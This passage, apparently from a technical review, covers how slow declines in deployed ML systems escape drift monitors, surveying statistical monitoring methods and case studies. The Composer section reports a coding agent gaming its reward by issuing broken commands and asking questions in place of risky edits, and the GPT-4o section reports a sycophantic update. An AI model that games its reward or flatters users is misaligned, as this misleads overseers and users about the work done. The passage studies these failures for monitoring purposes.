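MOSS has a second measure that would catch a decline that fast. It tracks the share of recommendations that score 3 or less, which was 28.4 percent in the same run, and warns if the seven-day figure is at least ten percentage points above the thirty-day one. If every recommendation became irrelevant within 57 days, this share would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a day and the gap would reach 14 percentage points. If the same collapse took sixteen weeks at a steady pace, the gaps on the two measures would settle at about 0.5 points and 7 percentage points. Both are too small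 to trigger a warning, and the check for sudden drops wouldn't trigger one either.

*MOSS* describes no absolute floor for the average score. The system does have a fixed threshold for individual recommendations, and any that scores 3 or less raises an alert. These alerts would become more frequent during a slow collapse, and reviewers might well notice. The team also intends the drift checks to complement regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples. Re-scoring would show whether the language model had become a stricter or more lenient judge, but it wouldn't reveal a decline in the recommendations, because the examples stay the same.

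The item alerts have already proved useful in the part of the site that suggests products to buy together, where 41.6 percent of recommendations scored 3 or less. The site was offering an adult horror novel to shoppers looking at a children's board book. An improved set of algorithms reduced the share to 9.8 percent in an offline comparison. If the fault was already there when monitoring began, comparing averages could not have found it, because both averages would have included the same share of low scores.

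However, the number of alerts also depends on how many the reviewers can handle. The team chose a scoring prompt that raises fewer alerts, partly for this reason. On a test set with human labels, it flagged 20 percent of recommendations instead of 24 percent, and caught 58 percent of the bad ones instead of 75 percent. This is a sensible response to limited staff. But if recommendations slowly got worse and the queue grew, the team would have the same reason to reduce alerts again, and the queue would no longer show the decline either.

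The warning limits are initial guesses, and the team has not yet measured how quickly they detect a real decline. A floor would be easy to add. For example, MOSS could warn whenever the seven-day average fell more than a point below its level in a month when people had checked the recommendations and found them good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a feedback-trained assistant happened quickly, when an update made GPT‑4o sycophantic. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal it had added and explains how the update got through testing.

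The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

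The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal reports that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

This failure of feedback training was sudden, and many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. The case therefore doesn't show that people would have noticed the same change spread over a year. In trials of each small step, users might have preferred the more flattering version every time.

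Before the release, people using their own judgment warned of a problem, but the favourable ratings outweighed their warning. OpenAI also had a fixed reference in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. But a written standard can't help detect a problem unless somebody tests the model against it. After the release, when far more people were using the model, user feedback helped expose the problem, although the same kind of evidence had earlier supported the update.

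It is unclear whether expert testers' unease reliably signals a problem. They may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on this. The company has still decided to let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### A habit that grew over several generations

In a more gradual change, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

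OpenAI applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. Some of the models' outputs then became training examples, which strengthened the habit and in effect made the models' earlier style part of the baseline for later training. The released GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

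Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, although no test score had fallen. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in their investigation. The investigators found that use of the word had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The cause became clear only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

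This is the closer of OpenAI's two cases to a moving baseline, although the environment wasn't getting worse and the habit did little harm. The habit was unusually easy to measure because anyone who suspected it could count how often one word appeared in old and new answers. It would have been harder to measure a model becoming slightly vaguer or less willing to disagree with each generation, because no single word would track the change.

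### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor updates Composer far more often than OpenAI updates its models. It could release a new version every five hours, or more than 30 a week. Jackson and colleagues report gains from the training behind these updates in a live trial of Composer 1.5. Users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster.

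These gains are evidence that training on user behaviour can work, but they reflect only short-term results. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while some software faults take months to cause trouble. The share of edits that users keep would also rise if programmers checked the code less carefully. Comparing two versions by randomly assigning users to them largely avoids this problem, but tracking the share over the long term would not.

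Besides issuing broken commands to avoid bad scores, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, so no single question would have looked suspicious. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often the model edited code and saw the rate falling steeply. They then changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

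They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. This is plausible for failures users can see, but complaints didn't stop the model from learning either trick, because the reward didn't count the failures. In the editing case, the evidence came from a record of past behaviour separate from the reward.

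### What each release is compared with

Before releasing a version of Composer, Cursor tests it to make sure it has no significant regressions from the previous one. Checking only against the previous version would allow small losses to accumulate, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor also compares new versions with much older ones.

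Cursor also changes its tests. The main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineering work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team regularly updates these tasks because users now give coding agents harder and longer work. The typical task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first. Updating the test is legitimate, since a test that every model passes can't show which is better, but it means that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

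Cursor accounts for changes to its benchmark by running old models on the new tasks, which gives it a fixed reference. On the third version of CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0 percent, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, a clear improvement across the three generations. The same method could show whether a week of five-hour updates had made Composer better or worse.

Other tests besides CursorBench cover code quality, how well the model follows instructions, and whether it avoids editing when a user has only asked a question. A model that edits too rarely would do well on that last test, which is a good reason to watch its editing rate in actual use too.

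Live trials have a different limitation, because the test and control groups share the same environment. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results. In a 160-day trial in two provinces, it produced 4.7 and 8.7 percent more sales than a control group working at the same time. *AIGQ* (2026) reports a ten-day trial on the shopping site Taobao, in which a system that suggests searches got more clicks when it learned from users every day.

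These trials show that the systems help, but comparing the two groups doesn't reveal a decline that affects both equally. The same is true of comparing two versions of medical software that read the same blurry scans. To notice a collapse in the market, somebody would have to compare sales with those from an earlier period.

### People became harder to please

User ratings depend on what people have come to expect, even though they seem to measure quality more directly than clicks or sales. Chatbot Arena, a public website, has produced unusually good evidence on this. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and then choose one, call it a tie, or say that both are bad.

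Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions had not changed, so people judged the same pairs of models repeatedly over time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

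Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. If q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r is the quality the voter requires, then

the vote is "both are bad" if max(q₁, q₂) < r

If the models do not change, the share can rise because r has risen, because voters look more closely and find more faults, or because people ask questions the models answer less well.

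People can choose the better of two answers without a standard like r, and those choices hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A ranking based on the winners would have looked stable while people became steadily less satisfied.

The main alternative explanation is that the questions became harder. The public records don't include the text of the questions, but they include the language, the length and several labels for difficulty. Accounting for the language and the difficulty labels reduces the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and it is still 1.30 for easy questions in English. Unrecorded differences between questions could explain the whole trend only if they mattered far more than all the recorded ones, which is possible but seems unlikely.

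Individual voters also became stricter over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the trend. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 percentage points a month. The records identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be households or offices. New voters were stricter too. Their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived, presumably because they had formed their expectations elsewhere.

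The most likely reason for the stricter votes is that AI was improving quickly. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site hardly changed, from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. Chen and colleagues can't prove that better models caused the stricter votes, because average model quality rose almost in a straight line over time, and other influences may have done the same. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make the next vote harsher, so any effect must build up more slowly.

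A company that trained on such votes would be mixing different standards, because an answer that people accepted in 2023 might count as a failure in 2024. If the company judged an unchanged model by its approval rating, it would also conclude that the model was getting worse. Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, seventeen appeared to decline.

Chen and colleagues used the same data to correct for people becoming stricter. For each of the eighteen models, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by continuing to show an old version of its assistant to a small share of users. If approval of both versions rose, the users or their requests would probably have changed, but a rise for only the new version would more likely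 be a real improvement.

If people now need better answers than they did in 2023, their stricter votes are right, and subtracting the trend would hide a real shortfall. Because it remains unclear which standard the company should use, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting approval by both a fixed standard and the current one.

### Whether standards fall when things get worse

If people judge an assistant by what they are used to, their standards should fall when everything around them gets worse. A declining assistant could then keep the same approval rating, as improving models on Chatbot Arena kept roughly the same rejection rate. The Arena study did not test this prediction, because the models were improving throughout.

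Two other findings make the prediction more plausible. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching rise in quality, so people's ratings can become more lenient as well as stricter. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of a deliberately impersonal assistant also rose over four weeks. But neither case involved a service that was getting worse.

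Standards may not fall as easily as they rise. Chen and colleagues note earlier research in which disappointing quality affected satisfaction more than unexpectedly good quality did. People who remember a better service may keep complaining for years. The Arena results suggest that newcomers could matter more, since they arrived with their own expectations. Newcomers who had never seen a declining service work well might accept it from the start, so average standards could fall even if no individual became more lenient.

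Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether using worse AI lowers the standard by which people judge it. Researchers would give some people a stronger AI model and others a weaker one for the same tasks, then ask everyone to rate the same saved answers. If the people who had used the weaker model gave higher ratings, that would be the first direct evidence of the effect. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether it lasts.

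## Trials of statistical tests for harmful change

With enough data, a test for any change will detect even a tiny one. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95 percent to 94.9 or 94.99. The fall to 94.9 percent would equal three standard errors after about 430,000 predictions. Retraining or replacing a model costs money, so developers may prefer to keep it until the loss is large enough to matter. Researchers have therefore built tests of whether error has risen by more than a stated tolerance above a fixed reference.

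Heinrichs's test concerns a model's quality μ at time t, a target g and a tolerance Δ. The change is relevant if

|μ(t) − g| > Δ

With a target of 95 percent and a tolerance of one point, accuracy may lie between 94 and 96 percent. Heinrichs sets an upper limit as well because an unexplained improvement also deserves investigation. The target can be a preset number or the average over an initial period, and later data don't change it.

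The procedure fits a smooth curve through the measured quality and raises an alarm when the curve leaves the tolerated range by more than a margin for noise, which covers the whole monitoring period at once. The procedure assumes that quality changes smoothly and that the correlation between successive errors fades quickly. Its false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as measurements become very frequent. Heinrichs reports that the procedure detected relevant changes better than the alternatives on simulated and real data. A developer who monitors accuracy this way needs a steady supply of correct answers to compare with the system's outputs.

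Heinrichs points out that μ can be any measured quantity. For the bearing detector, a test of prediction error would never raise an alarm, but the same test would if it were applied to the temperature itself, with the manufacturer's limit as the target. Most of the trials below monitor a model's error, so they measure how well a test detects that the model has become worse rather than that the environment has.

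### Looking after every observation

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, both build on a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Let R₀ be the model's nominal risk, meaning its expected loss under conditions where it is known to work well. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and could simply be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the expected losses at each step after deployment, the *running risk* is their average so far:

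R̄(t) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t

The test decides between two hypotheses, where ε is the tolerance:

H₀: R̄(t) ≤ R₀ + ε at every t

H₁: R̄(t) > R₀ + ε at some t

Nobody knows the true risks, so the monitor uses labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound U on R₀. It uses labelled data from after deployment to compute a lower bound L(t) on the running risk, and it raises an alarm when L(t) > U + ε.

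Ordinary confidence bounds don't account for repeated checks of the data. If a bound fails 5 percent of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent checks is 99.4 percent. Successive checks of a running average share most of their data, so failures build up more slowly, but an operator who never stops checking will still get a false alarm eventually.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. It relies on the same theorem by Ville that limits false alarms in conformal betting. Let S be the amount by which the observed losses add up to more than their expected values, and V a measure of how much they scatter. For any λ between 0 and 1, the quantity

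exp(λS − ψ(λ)V), with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ,

starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor averages this quantity over many values of λ and finds the largest S that keeps it below 1/δ. Dividing that S by t and subtracting the result from the observed average loss gives L(t).

If H₀ is true and both bounds hold, then L(t) ≤ R̄(t) ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε, so the test never raises an alarm. A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds fails, and the developer chooses how likely that is. This guarantee requires bounded losses and independent observations, but no assumption about how the world changes.

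The test eventually detects a slow decline because the reference risk R₀ stays fixed. If error rises by the same amount at every step, the running risk rises half as fast, so it passes the tolerance ε when the current error is about 2ε above R₀. A sudden failure after a long good record takes longer to detect, because the good days still count in the average. If the tolerance is 5 points and error jumps by 10 points after 1,000 good days, the running risk needs another 1,000 days to pass the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because they want to detect persistent degradation, and they note that other methods track the current risk instead.

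### A few labels to correct many guesses

Labels are often too expensive to collect in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues' *prediction-powered* monitor replaces the missing labels with a second model's predictions and uses a few true labels to correct them.

In an invented example, a model classifies bearings as sound or worn, and a larger model classifies the same bearings. The models disagree on 12 percent of 1,000 unopened bearings. Mechanics open another 50, chosen at random. The models disagree on 7 of these (14 percent), but the mechanics find that the first model was wrong about 10 (20 percent). Disagreement therefore understates the first model's error rate by about 6 points, and its corrected estimate is 12 + 6 = 18 percent.

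The 50 opened bearings alone would give an estimate of 20 percent with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. If six of the ten mistakes are among the seven disagreements, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points. Without the larger model, the mechanics would have to open about 79 bearings to get the same precision.

In general, the estimate is

η · (guessed loss on unlabelled data) + (true loss on labelled data) − η · (guessed loss on labelled data)

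The weight η is 1 in the example. Bad guesses from the second model add noise, which a lower weight reduces. At η = 0, only the true labels count. Because the monitor sets η using only earlier data, the estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are. The rest of the procedure is the sequential test above.

Zhang and colleagues tried the monitor on an image classifier whose input pictures gradually became noisier, one of the few trials of a slow decline. At each step the monitor received one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. They also monitored a small language model that answered quiz questions. From step 200 they added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them incorrectly.

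| Step at which | Noisier images | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| True risk passed the tolerated level | 600 | 280 |
| Monitor with labels and guesses raised an alarm | About 760 | About 500 |
| Monitor with the same labels only raised an alarm | About 800 | About 530 |

The guesses shortened the delay by about a fifth for the images and an eighth for the questions, and better guesses shortened it more. With a fixed weight, the average alarm on the language model came at step 528 when a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the guesses and at step 461 when GPT-4.1 did. Adjusting the weight lowered these averages to steps 509 and 450.

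In trials without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate for the language model stayed below its 15 percent target throughout. But the default settings allow a 25 percent chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, which is high, though a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

The method also assumes the few labels are correct. This is reasonable for the bearings, but an assistant's labels may be users' judgments. If users have come to accept worse work, the correction will include their lower standard.

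### Monitoring an adapting model without labels

Test-time adaptation has no labels, and a collapsing model can become more confident as it gets worse. Schirmer and colleagues adapt the sequential test to this case. They compare the running risk of the whole series of updated models with the risk of the original model, so small losses can't add up unnoticed.

In place of the missing errors, they use the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to its top answer. Labelled data from before deployment supply a threshold above which a prediction counts as uncertain. For plain mistakes, the monitor then estimates a minimum error rate roughly as follows:

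minimum error = share of uncertain predictions in use − share that were uncertain but correct before deployment

Suppose the model was originally uncertain about 10 percent of images, including 3 percent that it classified correctly. If it is now uncertain about 30 percent, the minimum error is 27 percent.

This is valid only if uncertainty remains a good enough guide to mistakes. The share of predictions that are uncertain but correct must not grow by more than the share that are confident but wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 30 percentage points of uncertain predictions are correct, and another 2 percent of predictions are confident but wrong. The true error is then 22 percent, so the supposed minimum of 27 percent is too high and could cause a false alarm.

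Overconfidence causes the opposite problem. If the updated model is confident in its wrong predictions, the minimum stays valid but may be too low to trigger an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues reduce this risk by running each updated model on the same original labelled images and choosing a new uncertainty threshold each time. A model that had collapsed into calling nearly everything a cat would also get most of those images wrong, so the best threshold would probably count almost every prediction as uncertain, which would trigger the alarm.

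Schirmer and colleagues report that their monitor detected excessive risk reliably, without false alarms, across several datasets, kinds of shift and adaptation methods. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with gradually noisier images, however, the monitor never raised an alarm during the period they examined. The model in that trial wasn't adapting, so the result doesn't contradict the original findings, but it shows that a monitor can meet its false-alarm guarantee and still miss a slow decline.

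### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

Other monitors look for inputs on which a model could easily have given different answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present one called D3M for a classifier that stays fixed after training:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one.
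2. Draw many batches from held-out normal data. For each batch, sample many alternative sets of answers, measure how often each set disagrees with the model's usual answers, and record the highest rate.
3. In use, calculate the same figure for a new batch and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95 percent of the recorded figures.

After calibration, which needs no labels, about 5 percent of batches will raise a false alarm if nothing has changed. The deployed monitor doesn't need the training data, which helps when those data are private medical records.

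Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records from different hospitals, two sets of everyday photographs, tissue slides, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report few false alarms when a shift was harmless, and detection rates competitive with earlier methods when it was harmful. Their proof that D3M can distinguish harmful from harmless shifts requires assumptions about the shift and the true labels, including that harmful shifts increase disagreement. If every plausible version of the model makes the same mistake, the disagreement rate won't reveal it.

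Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, apply a related idea to *prior-fitted networks*. These are pretrained models for tables of data that take a set of labelled rows as a prompt and classify new rows without further training. Their detector, CALD, does briefly train the last part of the network, but only as a test:

1. Set aside some labelled normal rows as an *anchor*.
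2. Take a batch of unlabelled rows and record the model's answers to them.
3. For 50 small training steps, reward the model for staying correct on the anchor and for abandoning its answers on the batch.
4. Record its final loss on the anchor, then restore the original weights.
5. Do this for 50 normal batches. Raise an alarm if a new batch leaves an anchor loss lower than about 95 percent of theirs.

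It may seem odd that a *low* loss signals trouble. On familiar rows, the model relies on the same features as it does on the anchor, so forcing it to abandon its answers also damages its work on the anchor. On unfamiliar rows, the two goals interfere less. If g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e the gradient of the loss that rewards disagreement, one training step changes the anchor loss by approximately

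−(step size) × (|g_a|² + g_a · g_e)

The product g_a · g_e is near zero when the goals don't conflict and strongly negative when they do, which keeps the anchor loss high. The proof that this works covers only very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets for which the researchers estimated it, but they measured the predicted difference in the gradients on nine of the ten.

The main trial used 14 datasets and two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. In seven datasets, the shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which the researchers count as harmful. The table shows their published alarm rates, averaged over the seven datasets in each group, and includes three of the 15 simpler methods they tested.

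| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Probability of the top answer | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 36% |
| MMD, a test for any change in the inputs | 94% | 83% |

As expected, the test for any change raises an alarm on most harmless shifts. CALD does much better, but it still raises an alarm on about half of the harmless batches. With TabICL, CALD has the same detection rate as monitoring the model's confidence, and somewhat fewer false alarms.

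Whether some of these alarms are false depends on how large a drop in accuracy the developer tolerates. On a bank-marketing dataset, CALD almost always raised an alarm after accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and a developer who tolerated only 4 points would count those alarms as correct. But CALD also raised an alarm on at least 92 percent of batches of hospital readmission data, where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The researchers prove that no monitor of this type can avoid the problem completely. Harm depends on whether more cases fall where the model makes mistakes, while the gradients respond to shifts anywhere in the data.

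CALD's guarantee also applies to only one batch at a time. With 50 calibration batches and a 5 percent setting, the false-alarm probability can reach 7 percent, so weekly checks could produce three or four false alarms a year. The guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose the training speed for each dataset. They found similar average performance with a single fixed speed.

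Both D3M and CALD compare new data with a fixed calibration set, so a slow shift in the inputs should trigger an alarm once it is large enough. In a controlled test, CALD's ability to separate shifted from normal batches rose from chance to perfect as the harm increased. But prior-fitted networks make it easy to replace the labelled rows in the prompt with recent ones. A developer who did this every month and recalibrated CALD each time would be comparing new data with a moving baseline.

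### Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged

None of the label-free monitors can detect a change that affects only outcomes, because they receive no outcome data. Pure concept shift is outside CALD's stated scope.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* used 1.37 million loans made over 11 years to test four measures that do not need repayment labels. The measures were based on the borrowers' details, the model's scores and its confidence. The study altered the data in different ways, and the measures moved clearly when the borrowers' details changed. When only the relation between borrowers and repayment changed, all four measures stayed exactly the same in every period. A test that uses repayment labels will be late, because in consumer credit they may take one to three years to arrive.

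The loan study also found that, with fixed references, ordinary changes over the years pushed its combined severity score to the maximum in later periods, so the score could not register an additional, harmful change. The separate measures still could, as long as borrowers' details had changed.

### How WATCH adapts and when it raises an alarm

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to both adapt to change and raise alarms. The system receives the true outcome after each prediction and runs two conformal tests, which bet on how new scores will rank among old ones. The main test uses prediction errors, and the other uses only the inputs, measuring how far each one lies from earlier data.

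At first the main test is an ordinary conformal test. When the input test detects a change, WATCH starts to adapt:

1. It freezes the set of old observations that serves as the reference for errors.
2. It trains a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and uses the result to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. It gives the old observations weights to match the new mix, and ranks each new error within this weighted set.
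4. It bets on the weighted ranks and raises an alarm if the capital passes a threshold. The weights are re-estimated as more inputs arrive.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and young patients have gone from 20 to 60 percent of admissions. Each old record of a young patient gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each record of an older patient gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the model used to make large errors for 5 percent of young patients and 20 percent of older ones, its overall rate of large errors was 17 percent and should be 11 percent for the new mix.

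An ordinary conformal test might raise an alarm because the errors have changed, even if they have only become smaller. WATCH raises no alarm because the weighted records predict that the rate of large errors will be 11 percent. If the rate instead remains at 17 percent, the ordinary test may detect nothing, even though the model is now doing worse on patients of the same age. WATCH can detect this harm because the rate is higher than predicted.

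The combination of the two tests gives a diagnosis:

| | Input test detects no change | Input test detects a change |
|---|---|---|
| **Main test raises no alarm** | No shift | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| **Main test raises an alarm** | Concept shift | Covariate shift too extreme for WATCH to adapt to |

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues monitored predictions of medical spending, using data from a US survey. After the first 500 people, they shifted the data towards younger and better-educated patients, whose spending is easier to predict. The ordinary test raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH raised none and narrowed its prediction intervals, which still contained the true value about 90 percent of the time.

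In another experiment, researchers brightened some of the pictures in a stream. WATCH raised no alarm when the brightening was slight and more than half the pictures were untouched, but it did when the brightening was severe and only 30 percent were untouched. The ordinary test raised an alarm even at the slight level. Across all the types of image corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms on mild shifts as the ordinary test, but it missed slightly more of the changes it should have caught in the mildest set.

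Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential risk test on harmful concept shifts. Each method had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Average delay with WATCH | Average delay with the risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 observations | 537 observations |
| Bicycle hire | 190 observations | 603 observations |
| Superconductors | 173 observations | 803 observations |

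WATCH was more than three times as fast, but the ordinary conformal test was too, so the weights don't explain the speed. The tests also detect different changes. The risk test lets the developer set a tolerance for a rise in error, which was zero in this comparison. WATCH has no such setting. Given enough data, it can respond to any lasting difference between the errors and the weighted records, including an improvement that the weights don't explain.

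WATCH's false-alarm guarantee also depends on accurate weights. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when a simple method estimated the weights, but adapted successfully to the same shift when a neural network estimated them. An alarm can therefore mean that the estimator failed, even if the model was working well. The guarantee also assumes that the frozen set is large enough to represent old errors accurately. The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition from the general theorem behind the method. Prinster and colleagues corrected this in the fifth version and showed that covariate shift satisfies the condition, so their experimental results remain valid.

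### A slow decline made of mild steps

Prinster and colleagues change the data at a single point in every experiment. They test different amounts of image brightening in separate runs, so no run tests a decline made up of many mild steps. WATCH's response to such a decline would depend on what is declining.

If a hospital's patients arrive sicker every year but each set of symptoms still predicts the same outcome, the input test detects the change and WATCH responds by starting to adapt. The weights then change to match the current patients, which makes them a moving baseline for the inputs. As long as the old records include enough people who were equally ill, the main test is not expected to raise an alarm.

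WATCH eventually runs out of comparable records as patients get sicker. For a rough calculation, suppose illness follows a bell curve whose average rises while its spread stays the same, and the weights are exact. After a rise of d standard deviations, n old records are equivalent to about n · exp(−d²) equally weighted ones. A thousand records are then equivalent to 368 after a rise of one standard deviation and 18 after a rise of two. After a rise of about three standard deviations, a typical new patient has more than 10 percent of the total weight, so WATCH with 90 percent prediction intervals treats the interval as uninformative and starts to bet more aggressively.

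If patients got sicker by a tenth of a standard deviation a year, WATCH would take about 30 years to raise an alarm. It would do so because the old records no longer resembled the new patients, and the alarm wouldn't show whether patients were worse off. An operator who looked at the input test would have known about the change much earlier, but WATCH doesn't treat that test as an alarm.

WATCH is better suited to detecting a worn bearing. Wear changes the temperature expected at a given wind speed, and the weights can't explain that change. WATCH adds each new error to its reference until the reference is frozen, so the reference can absorb some of the early wear. After that, a slowly growing error can't enter the reference, so WATCH should raise an alarm if the prediction model also stays fixed.

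The diagnosis is less reliable over long periods, because in most real systems some input will eventually drift. If the bearing wears out during an unusually hot summer, the weather triggers the input test and the wear triggers the main one. By the rules in the table, WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift, although the weather is harmless and the relation has changed.

A stream of gradually worsening pictures, like the one suggested for adapting classifiers, would test WATCH directly too.

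### Conversations that stay coherent as accuracy falls

A language model can start treating its own mistakes as normal within a single conversation, even though its weights don't change. Its earlier replies stay in the text it reads, so a wrong figure at turn 5 can become the starting point for turn 6. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether the replies contain any warning sign when this happens.

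Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each took part in 30 conversations of 100 turns. They tracked a budget, an inventory, a laboratory protocol or a series of project deadlines. Every turn added new events and included a question with an exact answer, and Şenol controlled how hard the questions were.

All three models' accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. It also fell in conversations where the questions stayed easy. When the models received a correct summary of the current state at each turn instead of the earlier conversation, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65 to 71 percent. This change removed the models' old mistakes, shortened the text and supplied the correct state, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

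Several measures of reply quality need no correct answers, so an operator could calculate them in use. For GPT-4o-mini they changed as follows:

| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similar wording when the model answers again | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency: the same answer when the model answers again | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: no contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

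Stability rose while accuracy fell sharply. Consistency fell mostly after accuracy had already dropped, and it rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer every time.

Şenol applied three checks to possible warning signals, and no signal passed any of them.

The initial collapse happened within 20 turns, too early for the detectors to have collected a reference for normal behaviour. The conversations with steady difficulty, which should have defined normal, also collapsed, so even a fixed reference would have recorded the failure as normal.

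Detecting later changes was easier in principle, because Şenol used the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder or easier on schedule. This left 33 turns in which to detect the change. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy, which requires the correct answers, detected the change in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 conversations, respectively, where difficulty never changed.

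The remaining check was whether a signal triggered an alarm before accuracy did in more than one model. A later analysis used a different detector. Among conversations where both coherence and accuracy triggered alarms, coherence did so first in 3 of 5 with GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 with Llama and 1 of 7 with Gemma.

Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. If a detector compares the average accuracy of the last W turns in m conversations with a limit, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

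(z_α · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁) / √(mW)

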